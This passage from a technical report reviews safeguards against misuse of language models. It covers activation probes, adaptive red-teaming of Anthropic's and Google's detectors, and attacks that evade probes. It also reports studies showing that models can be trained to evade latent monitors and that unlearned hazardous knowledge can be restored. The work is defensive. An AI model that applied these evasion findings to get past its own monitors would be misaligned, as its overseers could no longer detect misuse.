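The main reported figure is 0.9885, and the probe scored between 0.971 and 0.989 on the five codes. Three other probe designs showed the same pattern. Before the extra training, all four probes ranked coded requests only slightly better than chance. Afterwards, they did almost as well as on plain text, though none had been trained on coded examples.

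A probe can detect what a request means only if the model can decode the request. Otherwise, the model's activations contain little information about the meaning. This gap is usually tolerable, because a model that cannot decode a request can hardly answer it.

The principle also gives probes an advantage over separate text classifiers. When someone trains a model to read a new code, the model's activations begin to carry the decoded meaning, and an existing probe may detect it immediately. A text classifier would have to learn the code separately. This could help a developer who lets customers train their own versions of a model, since some customers might teach it a code.

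Partly understood text could be more of a problem, because a model might decode enough of a request to give some help while the probe's score stays below the threshold. He and colleagues compared each model only before and after its training, so their results don't show whether detection improves as quickly as the model's ability to answer. They also report only plain AUROC for this test.

A probe may miss a request even if the model understands it. The probes from Wang and colleagues missed most of the harmful prompts that the models identified as harmful when asked. The model's understanding limits what a probe can detect, and the probe's training data affects how close it gets to that limit.

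### Innocent text with alarming words

Words such as "kill", "bomb" and "virus" also appear in harmless questions about software, history and medicine. XSTest includes harmless prompts that contain such words, and Wang and colleagues found that their probes flagged between 40% and 80% of them.

XSTest pairs each kind of harmless prompt with a harmful counterpart, such as "How can I kill a person?" for the question about a Python process. Tsatsos trained probes on these pairs and tested each probe on kinds of prompt left out of its training. The probes had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93, while the best classifier that used only the text reached 0.73. On matched prompts, activations therefore provide information that simple text statistics do not.

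The advantage shrank on OR-Bench. The last column of the table gives the share of harmless but alarming-sounding OR-Bench prompts that each probe flagged at its default threshold, an estimated 0.5 probability of harm.

| Detector | AUROC, XSTest | AUROC, OR-Bench | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
| Probe on Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
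| Probe on Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |
| Text-only classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 | Not reported |

At the same threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of OR-Bench's harmful prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. The probes therefore separated alarming text from ordinary text well, but were much worse at telling whether an alarming request was harmful. Some of these errors may be due to wrong labels, because Tsatsos relied on OR-Bench's own moderation to decide which prompts were harmful. The probes had also trained on only 450 short prompts, far fewer than a production probe would use.

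He and colleagues built a similar test for biology. They took 64 alarming terms, such as the names of dangerous agents, and had a model put them into harmless tasks like crossword clues, translations and questions about word origins. After a second model removed anything even slightly suspicious, 448 prompts remained. Every probe ranked cases less well on this set than on the usual biology tests. A text classifier fine-tuned for the task also did worse, so false alarms from keywords are not unique to probes.

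Their method, which requires several high-scoring windows, avoids some of these mistakes. An earlier probe design wrongly flagged a novelist's question about whether "Neo-Ebola" was a believable name for a fictional disease, but theirs did not. Most of the probes, including theirs, still wrongly flagged questions about how to progress in *Plague Inc.*, a game in which the player spreads a disease. Conversations about the game's strategy use outbreak vocabulary throughout, so requiring several high-scoring windows doesn't help.

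Expert conversations cause the same difficulty. A long discussion between biologists can produce high scores in many windows because technical terms appear throughout. He and colleagues acknowledge that their probe performs worse in such conversations. With Llama-3.1-8B, its log-space AUROC was 0.96 when the innocent examples were ordinary chats, but 0.68 on a set of only biology conversations. The restricted examples also differed between these sets, so the innocent ones may not account for the whole drop.

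The chemistry tests give a cleaner comparison because they all use the same restricted examples. The probe's log-space AUROC was near-perfect against exam questions, 0.88 against real conversations about other subjects, 0.81 against graduate-level science questions, and 0.68 against real users' chemistry questions. The difficulty therefore comes partly from advanced or specialised content and partly from the untidy way people write to a chatbot.

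Single words can also cause errors in the high-stakes probes. One probe flagged a message from someone who had used the emergency exit to collect a food delivery, but stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency". Reassuring language, as in a request about "responsible money laundering", could instead cause the probe to miss something serious.

An average FPR doesn't show how unevenly false positives are distributed among users. Suppose a probe flags 0.1% of ordinary users' conversations and 10% of those from biologists, who account for one conversation in 200. The overall FPR is about 0.15%, which looks acceptable, but a biologist who has ten conversations a week would trigger one false alarm a week on average. Developers should therefore report the FPR for expert users separately.

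### A changed model

Developers often release several models built on the same base, and each may need its own probe. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One was the developer's chat version. The other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had made by training the base on 800,000 examples that came mostly from a stronger model (distillation).

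The probe ranked prompts about as well on all eight successors as on the base model. Its AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on XSTest and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on OR-Bench.

This happened even though the successors' activations had changed considerably. Tsatsos measured the direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one in each model and found that it had rotated by 17° to 35° in the successors. Directions unrelated to safety rotated by similar amounts under distillation, so the rotation was a general effect of the training.

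A probe can still work after such a rotation because movement at right angles to its direction w does not affect its score. If the two groups of scores follow bell curves of equal width and the only change is a rotation by an angle θ, the separation between the groups shrinks to cos θ times its original value. A rotation of 30° leaves 87% of the separation, which would lower an AUROC of 0.90 to about 0.87. On the distilled models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the 82% to 86% this rule predicts.

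The threshold transferred less well. At the default threshold, the same probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled models. A developer who checked only the AUROC after switching models would have missed this increase in false alarms.

These results apply to successors of the same base model. Tsatsos notes that the directions Anthropic used to detect its sleeper agents worked across models with a shared base but not across different bases. The study also covers only Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models and one distillation method. The chat models received raw text without their usual formatting.

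Before reusing a probe on a successor model, a developer should test it there on labelled examples, including expert conversations, and set a new threshold. Fitting a new probe to the successor raised the AUROC on XSTest by only 0.006 to 0.033 over the transferred one, so the developer can use the old probe until a new one is ready.

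## Testing against deliberate evasion

An attacker whose request fails can change it and try again. A static test doesn't capture this because it runs a fixed set of prompts through the detector once. In an adaptive test, people or software keep revising their attacks against the detector being tested.

### Why old jailbreaks make a detector look safer

Kramár and colleagues at Google tested the probe they selected on the same underlying requests in two forms. It missed 2.41% of them in publicly known jailbreaks and 42.46%, about 18 times as many, when a model had rewritten each one as a story.

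People found the known jailbreaks by attacking other systems, so these jailbreaks don't target a new probe's weaknesses. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues raise this problem about their own comparison. Their probes read the activations of a Claude 3 model, but the prompts came from red-teamers who had attacked Claude 3.5 models without knowing about the probes. The researchers call for adaptive red-teaming before anyone takes the results at face value.

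Other defences have failed in the same way. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and hidden instructions. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Automated methods missed some successful attacks, so the researchers also ran a competition with over 500 human participants.

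*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2024) found that inputs optimised against a known probe could often cut its true positive rate from 100% to 0%. The same kinds of probe usually caught at least 90% of ordinary jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%.

*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) reports that a probe on a Llama model caught every attack of two fixed kinds but only 65% of adaptive attacks, which were selected to give the probe low scores. A more specialised probe on a Mistral model caught none of the adaptive attacks. In another test, the Llama probe stopped every attack but also every harmless text of the same form, so testing it on attacks alone would have made its detection look perfect.

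Static tests are still a useful quick check after each change to a detector. Failing on old jailbreaks shows that a probe is weak, but passing doesn't rule that out.

### What the attacker can see

An adaptive test also has to specify how much the attacker knows. The table lists three levels of access, from weakest to strongest, adapted from Nasr and colleagues.

| What the attacker can see | Who might have this access |
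|---|---|
| Only the answers, including whether the system blocked one | An ordinary user of a hosted model |
| Also the detector's scores | An insider, or a customer of a service that returns scores |
| Also the weights of the model and the probe | Someone who has stolen both, or downloaded them from an open release |

An attacker may know how a detector works but be unable to query the developer's own copy. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) treats such attackers as a separate group. Anthropic and Google have published the designs of their probes, so both should assume that attackers know how the probes work.

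Bailey and colleagues tested the worst case, in which the attacker has full access. When attackers could see scores but not weights, their attacks worked less well but still weakened every probe. An ordinary user has even less information. Someone who has the weights can also run the model without the probe, so a probe protects only a model that the developer hosts.

An attacker who controls training has another advantage, because models can learn to evade probes, including ones absent from their training, as *Neural Chameleons* (2025) found. This matters mainly to developers who let customers train their own versions of a model. *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* (2026) reports that off-the-shelf models do not yet manage such evasion unaided. Evasion may also depend on how a probe combines its token scores. In *RL-Obfuscation* (2025), trained models evaded probes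 that used the mean or median score, while attention probes and probes that used the maximum score remained effective.

### Anthropic's red-teaming

The most extensive published test of a system that includes a probe comes from Anthropic, which pays people to attack its safeguards. Its first programme ran for two months, and 183 participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues later tested four systems with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants looked for a single strategy that would work on all eight, because someone who wants to build a weapon needs answers to many questions. The top reward was between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the campaign.

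To grade an answer, a language model first lists the key details in an answer from a model without safeguards. Other calls to a language model then check how many of these details the attacker obtained. The attacker's answer counts as a success if it contains at least half as many of the listed details as the unguarded model's answer. An attack that succeeds on at least six of the eight questions is a "high-risk vulnerability". In this report, an attack is universal if it succeeds on all eight.

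Testers need to grade the answers that get past a detector because evading it often makes them worse. Counting every unblocked answer as a success would therefore overstate the danger. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% of the questions right on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, but its accuracy fell to 49% and 32.3% under two evasion strategies that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested. The difference between the two strategies suggests, however, that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

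The table gives the results for the four systems. The intervals are 95% ranges for the underlying rate, calculated from the counts.

| System | Guarded model | High-risk findings | Queries | Findings per 1,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010–0.032 |
| One exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001–0.032 |
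| Cascade of two text classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003–0.021 |
| Probe, then text classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001–0.028 |

The system with the probe had the lowest rate and takes by far the least compute to run. Its red-teamers worked for about 1,736 hours and found no universal attack. Their one high-risk finding took 30 hours. Participants had found four universal attacks against the separate classifiers, which took 27 hours on average, and one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

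### How much the counts prove

The interval for the probe system overlaps almost the whole interval for the separate classifiers. One finding is compatible with an expected number anywhere from 0.025 to 5.57, and dividing those limits by 198 gives the range in the table. If the two systems were equally weak and their 14 findings fell at random among their combined 893,000 queries, the probe system would have one finding or none about 15% of the time. The data therefore favour the probe system but don't establish that it is more robust.

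Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat every query as an independent attempt. The red-teamers who tested the probe system sent about 114 queries an hour, so presumably many were small variations on the same idea.

The four tests also differed in ways that could affect the rates. The guarded models changed, and newer models may refuse more requests on their own, although Cunningham, Wei and colleagues argue that the classifiers matter most. For the cascade and the probe system, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with grading lists, and raised the top reward to $35,000. These changes probably helped the attackers. But Anthropic also stopped charging queries against a limited credit, which may have encouraged people to send more queries and lowered the number of findings per query. It also paid less for attacks that worked on only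 some questions, which may have discouraged people from submitting them.

If universal attacks turn up at a constant rate, finding none in 1,736 hours is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average of one every 580 hours. Ten people working full time could put in 580 hours in under two weeks.

Nobody in the paid programme found a universal attack on the cascade of two text classifiers either, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The programme's failure to find an attack therefore doesn't show that none exists.

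Automated attackers have since improved. In November 2026, Anthropic announced Anvil, a system built on Claude that searches for weaknesses in safeguards. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026) that Anvil found a more severe jailbreak than human testers in 23 of 24 biology settings and tied with them in the other. In one earlier programme, people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a high-severity jailbreak for only one of eight questions. Counts from human red-teaming may therefore understate how many weaknesses a system has, though developers can use the same kind of tool to find them before attackers do.

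### Google's disguised attacks

Google used a model instead of people to write new attacks. The table shows how often each detector missed these attacks and how often it flagged short, legitimate security questions.

| Detector | Disguised attacks missed | Legitimate security questions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 42.46% | 6.71% |
| Similar probe, scored with MultiMax | 22.97% | 12.75% |
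| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.65% | 14.09% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.87% | 6.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 41.76% | 25.50% |

The selected probe missed twice as many disguised attacks as Flash, partly because Flash flags questions more readily. The MultiMax version flagged slightly fewer legitimate questions than Flash and missed slightly more attacks. Pro flagged the same share of legitimate questions as the selected probe but missed fewer attacks, so the text classifiers still have some advantage.

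Kramár and colleagues call these attacks adaptive, but the final test set is fixed and has only one round of rewriting. They had first built an attacking model that received feedback over several turns. It did no better with feedback than with the same number of independent first attempts, so they dropped the feedback. A more capable attacker could make better use of feedback. The researchers write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks.

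Google's result looks much worse than Anthropic's partly because the two companies measured different things. Google counted single requests that got past one detector, while Anthropic counted strategies that worked on at least six of eight questions. A strategy with an independent 42% chance of getting past the detector on each question would succeed on six or more only about 6% of the time. Google's probe also read one layer and only the prompt, while Anthropic's read every layer throughout the exchange and worked with a text classifier.

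### Combining detectors

A second detector helps if it catches attacks that the first one misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two detectors that check the same input:

share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares each detector misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If each misses 10% and the misses are independent, 1% of cases get past both. With a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% do, which halves the benefit of adding the second detector.

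Averaging the scores of Anthropic's probe and text classifier stopped more attacks than using either alone, but that test used recorded attacks. An attacker working against the combined system will look for inputs that get past both, and these may be easier to find than the test results suggest.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards, including two probes, on two older and fairly small open models. The safeguards tended to fail on the same harmful requests, largely because some requests are easier to get answered regardless of the defence. One probe separated ordinary harmful and harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.93 but blocked none of the attacks designed to evade it. A text classifier cut the success rate of one attack method from 74% to 3%, but a different method using a thirtieth of the search effort succeeded 19% of the time.

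Testing the safeguards separately also underestimated how many harmless test prompts the combined system would refuse (60% predicted, 83% actual) and how many attacks would succeed. A developer should therefore red-team the complete system, including the software that connects its parts. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found in their tests that bugs in this software could work as jailbreaks.

In a cascade, the text classifier checks only the exchanges that the probe flags, unless the developer also sends it a random sample of the rest. With a 1% sample, if an attacker gets 100 exchanges past the probe, there is a 63% chance that the classifier will check at least one of them.

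### Hiding scores

A developer can easily keep a detector's scores private, so attackers can't measure precisely whether each change to a prompt helped. But attackers still learn something when the system blocks an answer. Anthropic tells users when it blocks a request to Fable 5, which is fair to the many who have good reasons for asking but also shows attackers which prompts failed.

Adding randomness to the monitor's decisions would make each block less informative to an attacker, but Kramár and colleagues advise against it because the attacker could resubmit a request until it got through by chance. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* instead proposes a monitor that depends on a secret key. The paper's tests exclude attackers who can query the monitor, so they don't cover a product that reveals which requests it blocks.

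Secrecy also protects less if different detectors share weaknesses. Bailey and colleagues found that attacks on one probe sometimes worked on others, so an attacker might develop an attack on a substitute probe. Hiding scores is worth doing because it takes almost no effort, but a developer should not rely on it.

### Retraining on new attacks

When someone reports a new attack, the developer can generate variations of it and retrain the detector. Anthropic did this in June 2026 after Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the new classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during routine programming.

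The 99% applies to a known technique, so it is weak evidence about the next one. In a laboratory experiment by Bailey and colleagues, a defender retrained a probe on each round of successful attacks, but the attacker still found new ones after more than 70 rounds. That attacker had full access to every new version of the probe. Against a hosted system, a new attack may take a skilled person tens of hours, so retraining can still slow attackers down, although tools like Anvil reduce the work required. The developer should also keep some of the new attacks for testing.

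Not every finding calls for an urgent response. Anthropic has drafted a five-level scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, from 0 to 4. The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new scores 0, even if it evades the detector in a clever way. In the Amazon case, several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities.

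### Watching accounts over time

Finding a way past a detector usually takes many failed attempts, which leave a record. To exclude people who were not really red-teaming, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues counted only queries from participants whose refusal rate was above 5%. By comparison, their probe system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

Because of this difference, a developer can detect attackers even if some of their requests get through. Suppose the developer reviews every account that triggers three or more refusals in 200 exchanges. If refusals are independent, this rule selects about one ordinary account in 6,500 and 99.7% of accounts with a refusal rate of 5%. It also selects about a third of the biologists or security experts whose legitimate work triggers refusals 1% of the time, so a person should look at each account before the developer suspends it.

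An attacker can spread attempts over several accounts, and someone who already has a working attack may trigger few refusals. Checks that run after the conversation can help with both problems, because they can detect patterns across accounts and give the attacker no immediate feedback. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude's assessments of its own conversations have revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. At a false positive rate of 1%, these assessments flagged 94% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated as high priority. Although checks after the conversation run too late to block an answer, they can limit how long an attack keeps working.

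Red-teaming programmes largely leave out account restrictions, so participants can keep trying after hundreds of refusals. Their results could therefore understate how well a deployed system protects against a persistent attacker with one account.

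## Comparing probes with unlearning

A probe leaves restricted knowledge in the model, so an attacker who evades detection gets a real answer. Unlearning is meant to remove that knowledge by changing the model's weights. The change remains when someone downloads or steals the weights, whereas a probe is separate software that people running their own copy can leave out.

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argued that companies hosting their own models should use unlearning too. Jailbreaks get around refusal training, and customers who fine-tune a model through the company's service can put dangerous knowledge back into it. The company could run unlearning after the fine-tuning and before anyone uses the model.

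They also expected unlearning to hurt defenders as much as attackers in fields like cybersecurity. Their solution was to give the public the unlearned model and let approved users, such as security professionals and virologists, use the original. This requires two sets of weights, whereas Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share one.

### Measuring what a model has forgotten

Li and colleagues built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark to measure progress. The first release had 4,157 multiple-choice questions, and the version used since has 3,668, as *Exploration Hacking* (2026) describes. Of these, 1,987 are about cybersecurity and the rest are about biology and chemistry. Each question has four options, so random guessing gives about 25% accuracy. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and the set cost over $200,000 to develop.

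Publishing questions on how to make smallpox would itself be dangerous, so the benchmark covers knowledge one step away from it. Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels. A model should keep the first, general biology, such as what mitochondria do. The benchmark leaves out the most dangerous level, such as a recipe for smallpox, and tests the level in between, which includes methods for reconstructing viruses from their genetic sequence. The assumption is that a model that loses the middle level will also be unable to help with the most dangerous one.

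Li and colleagues interpret low scores more confidently than high ones. A low-scoring model probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a high-scoring model may still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

Researchers also have to check what else the model has lost. They often use MMLU, a broad exam covering subjects from the humanities to science, as *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) does. An ideal method would lower the model's WMDP score to 25% and leave its MMLU score unchanged.

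### RMU, the method published with WMDP

Li and colleagues released an unlearning method with the benchmark. They first called it CUT, but it is now better known as RMU, for representation misdirection for unlearning. It needs two collections of text: "forget" texts about the hazardous subject and "retain" texts about other things. Training then minimises

loss = L_forget + α L_retain

L_forget = average over forget tokens of ‖h_t − c u‖²

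L_retain = average over retain tokens of ‖h_t − h⁰_t‖²

Here h_t is the activation vector for token t at one chosen layer of the model being trained, and h⁰_t is the same token's vector in a frozen copy of the original model. The vector u is a fixed random unit vector, and c sets how far along u the activations should go. The first term pushes the activations for every token of a hazardous text towards the same meaningless vector, which leaves the later layers with little information about the text. The second term keeps the activations on other texts close to those of the original model, and α sets the weight of this term.

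Suppose the vectors have only two numbers, with u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 5, so the target is (3, 4). A token from a text on nerve agents has h = (2, −1), and its squared distance from the target is 1 + 25 = 26. A token from a cookery article has h = (1.1, 0.4), and its squared distance from its vector in the frozen copy, (1.0, 0.5), is 0.02. With α = 100, the loss for these two tokens is 26 + 100 × 0.02 = 28. Training can reduce the loss a lot by moving the nerve agent token towards the target. But if the same change moved the cookery token half a unit from its original position, that token would add 100 × 0.25 = 25 to the loss.

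Both terms can be small only if the model treats hazardous text differently from other text. The loss requires the model's activations to be disrupted when the hazardous subject comes up, but it doesn't require the model to lose any facts, so RMU in effect trains a topic detector into the weights. On a model trained this way, a developer could probably detect the topic with a linear probe that uses u as its weights, without any fitting. In the example, u·h would be about 5 for the nerve agent token and 1 for the cookery token.

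Li and colleagues reported that their unlearning method greatly reduced WMDP scores while mostly preserving MMLU scores. They also found that linear probes could not recover the lost knowledge from the unlearned model's activations. This doesn't show that the knowledge is gone from the weights. If unlearning disrupts the model's processing early enough, the model never recalls the fact, so a probe can't find it in the activations even if the weights still hold it.

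### Whether the knowledge is gone

In 2024, Deeb and Roger found early evidence that unlearning often leaves information in a model's weights. They retrained unlearned models on some of the supposedly deleted facts, and accuracy on other, unrelated ones returned to 88% of its original level. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* concluded that the techniques of the time were much closer to refusal training than to removing information.

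The most detailed evidence is from the second part of Shone and Dunlap's November 2026 study of neurons, which also tested neurons as detectors. They examined public checkpoints (saved versions of models) that other researchers had trained to forget the cybersecurity part of WMDP. According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press report, there were 23 checkpoints, and some scored close to 25% on the usual test, in which a model picks a letter from A to D.

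Shone and Dunlap then removed the answer letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the text of the four answers. On this test, 14 of the 23 checkpoints still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions the model had got right before unlearning.

The two tests can disagree because they require different things from the model. For example, an unlearned model might give the letters A to D probabilities of 0.24, 0.26, 0.25 and 0.25 on a question whose correct answer is A, and so get it wrong. If the same question comes without options, the model might give the text of answer A a probability of 0.004 and the other three texts 0.001 or less. The correct answer is still unlikely, but it is at least four times as likely as any of the other three.

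Shone and Dunlap found that the methods hide knowledge in two main ways. In the first, text about cybersecurity acts like a backdoor trigger and disrupts the model's internal computation, much as one would expect from the RMU loss. According to 新智元, the methods that looked most successful on the usual test worked this way.

The second kind of unlearning suppresses the answer in the model's last layers, after it seems to have emerged about halfway through. Four algorithms work this way: gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR. After unlearning with these methods, some neurons that respond to all text were 3 to 50 times as active as before, and with TAR the increase could reach hundreds of times.

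Both kinds of unlearning can be easy to undo. In several models, Shone and Dunlap restored some of the suppressed answers to first place by resetting only a few dozen of each model's roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state. They also found that two other methods, K-FADE and CUT, shift the activations on cybersecurity questions in one common direction. Removing that direction raised the share of questions with the correct answer in first place from 32–47% to 72–84%.

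The count of 14 may therefore be too low. If those shares come from the same test, K-FADE and CUT ranked the correct answer first on fewer than half of the questions. The 14 would then exclude them, even though one simple change could recover most of their knowledge.

An attacker who can only send prompts might get less out of these models than the ranking test suggests. Ranking four given answers requires a model only to recognise the right one, which is easier than recalling it and much easier than writing a working attack. The result is also limited in scope, because the checkpoints covered only cybersecurity.

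A Microsoft study published a week later used only prompts. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*, report that standard tests can suggest a model has forgotten something, but that changing the questions and using strategic prompts gave different results. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) states that the researchers recovered facts in up to 84.3% of tests. That is the highest figure, not a typical one, but it means that an ordinary user of a hosted model may sometimes get past unlearning without access to the weights.

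An unlearned model with a topic switch resembles a model guarded by a topic probe. Both depend on recognising the subject, so an attacker may get past either by disguising it. Both can affect harmless questions on the same subject. But the switch has no threshold that a developer can adjust, produces no log of alarms and cannot make an exception for a vetted user. Its main advantage is that it is part of the weights, but this matters less if changing a few dozen neurons is enough to disable it.

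### Detecting the topic, then changing the activations

Some newer methods separate the two steps that RMU combines. They leave the model's weights unchanged, detect the restricted topic with an explicit rule, and change the activations only when the rule applies. One example is GUARD-IT, from *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026).

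Before the model is deployed, the software sorts the texts to be forgotten into clusters by subject. For each cluster, it stores the average activation vector at one layer, about a quarter of the way up the model. It also stores an average for ordinary texts, r. When a prompt arrives, a separate language model with 22 million parameters turns it into a vector, which the software compares with the centre of each cluster. If no similarity reaches 0.55, the model runs unchanged.

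Otherwise, the software averages the stored vectors of the matching clusters into one vector, p, and removes the part that p shares with ordinary text:

v = p − (p·r / ‖r‖²) r

It then rescales v to the typical length of an activation vector, subtracts a fraction α of it from the current activation h, and restores h to its original length:

h′ = (h − αv) × ‖h‖ / ‖h − αv‖

For instance, let p = (3, 1) and r = (0, 2). The shared part is (0, 1), and subtracting it from p gives v = (3, 0), which is rescaled to (5, 0) if a typical activation has length 5. With h = (3, 4) and α = 0.2, subtracting αv from h gives (2, 4), and rescaling this to length 5 gives about (2.24, 4.47). The activation has turned about 10 degrees away from the forbidden subject. Turani and colleagues keep the length fixed because changes in length can destabilise the later layers.

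GUARD-IT lowered accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 43.10% to 26.47%, while accuracy on general knowledge questions fell only from 58.90% to 58.05%. Guessing gives 25%, so GUARD-IT removed about 92% of the accuracy above chance. But several of the checkpoints that Shone and Dunlap examined also looked successful when measured by multiple-choice accuracy, and Turani and colleagues say that the knowledge stays in the weights. They intend GUARD-IT for models whose weights remain private.

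Most of the GUARD-IT tests use TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors. Researchers teach a model facts about these authors and then try to make it forget some of them, so they can compare the result with a model that never learned those facts. GUARD-IT kept general ability within 0.01 of the original on a scale from 0 to 1 in all six Llama tests. The topic detector is essential to the method, because when the researchers removed it and applied one vector to every prompt, general ability in the smallest model fell to zero.

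Turani and colleagues also tested whether changing the activations does more than refusing. They kept the gate but replaced the rotation with an instruction to refuse. On a forgetting score from 0 to 1, this version scored 0.13 when the goal was to forget 1% of the authors and 0.14 when it was 5%, compared with 0.68 and 0.63 for GUARD-IT. The score depends on the probability the model assigns to the true answer, which an instruction to refuse hardly changes.

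This is a good argument that refusal isn't forgetting, but it is weak evidence about which one protects a hosted model better. A user never sees the probability of an answer the software has blocked. The comparison used an instruction that the model could ignore, while a probe can stop the answer. GUARD-IT also didn't achieve complete forgetting. With 5% of the authors removed, a statistical test could still distinguish the model in that comparison from one that had never learned about them.

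The gate depends only on the user's text and a small separate model, so it will probably stay closed if a request is in a code that the large model can decode but the small one cannot. Turani and colleagues report that GUARD-IT held up against rewording and seven families of jailbreak, but those tests don't cover an attacker who keeps adapting to the gate. A developer could instead use a probe as the gate, which might avoid the problem with coded requests because the probe would benefit from whatever the large model had decoded.

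SAE features offer another way to do this. A developer chooses features linked to the restricted subject and counts the tokens on which they are active. If the share passes a threshold, the software forces these features to a low value. For feature i, with strength f_i and decoder vector d_i, setting the strength to s changes the activation to

x′ = x + (s − f_i) d_i

With f_i = 3 and s = −2, this subtracts five times d_i from x. On prompts below the threshold, x does not change, so an occasional mention of a virus need not affect the answer. Such a guardrail has the same problems as detectors that use SAE features, including misleading feature descriptions and features that respond only to English text.

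### Filters that go by the name of unlearning

Some researchers count a system as having unlearned a subject if it refuses to discuss it. *ICCU*, by Pan and Wang (2026), leaves the model's weights and activations unchanged. It clusters the texts to be forgotten and has a language model write a short rule for each cluster, such as a rule against detailed instructions for making hazardous agents. A quick comparison of vectors then picks out prompts close to a cluster, and a language model decides whether a rule applies. This is a cascade like those used with probes, except that its first stage works on the text.

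The table shows the share of questions that each system refused. The baseline uses a language model to judge whether a question falls within the forbidden subject. Pan and Wang adapted it from work on guardrails by Thaker and colleagues (2024).

| Model and system | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, baseline | 47.0% | 59.6% | 75.7% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, ICCU | 96.0% | 94.3% | 95.3% | 3.3% |
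| Llama-3-8B, baseline | 39.5% | 63.7% | 32.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, ICCU | 96.8% | 97.1% | 93.4% | 3.1% |

ICCU refused far more of the hazardous questions and far fewer of the general ones. A false positive rate of about 3% would still be much too high for blocking answers in a large public product, where developers aim for 0.1% or less. However, MMLU differs from ordinary traffic because it includes subjects such as virology and computer security, which are close to what WMDP covers.

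These methods are convenient when requests to forget keep arriving, as they may with personal data. ICCU adds a rule for each new subject and deletes it if someone withdraws the request. The developer can also discard the original texts once ICCU has written the rules, which helps when the developer has no right to keep them. GUARD-IT took 1.3 to 10.6 minutes on one processor to prepare its stored vectors. Turani and colleagues carried out ten requests in a row without the damage that repeated retraining can cause. A trained probe is less suited to this task because it would need labelled examples for each new person.

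### Leaving the knowledge out of training

If unlearning mostly hides knowledge, a developer can instead use data filtering to avoid teaching it to the model. Before training begins, the developer screens the training texts, usually with a classifier, and removes those about the restricted subject. In August 2025, Anthropic published an experiment, listed on its *Alignment Science Blog*, in filtering out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

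Restricted knowledge seems much harder to restore when it is filtered out of the training data than when it is unlearned. Researchers trained open models on filtered data, then fine-tuned them on up to 300 million tokens to bring back dangerous biology knowledge, and the models remained resistant throughout. The tests had the models complete the answers to WMDP questions instead of choosing a letter. This makes the result more convincing than a low multiple-choice score, because a model can't appear to lack the knowledge just by failing to pick the right letter.

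The classifier has to make a very large number of correct decisions because a training set can contain billions of documents. Otherwise harmless documents often include some restricted information. A chemistry textbook, for example, may have one dangerous passage among hundreds of useful pages. The developer can remove the passage by removing the whole book, but then the model learns less chemistry. Filtering single tokens instead of whole documents improves this trade-off.

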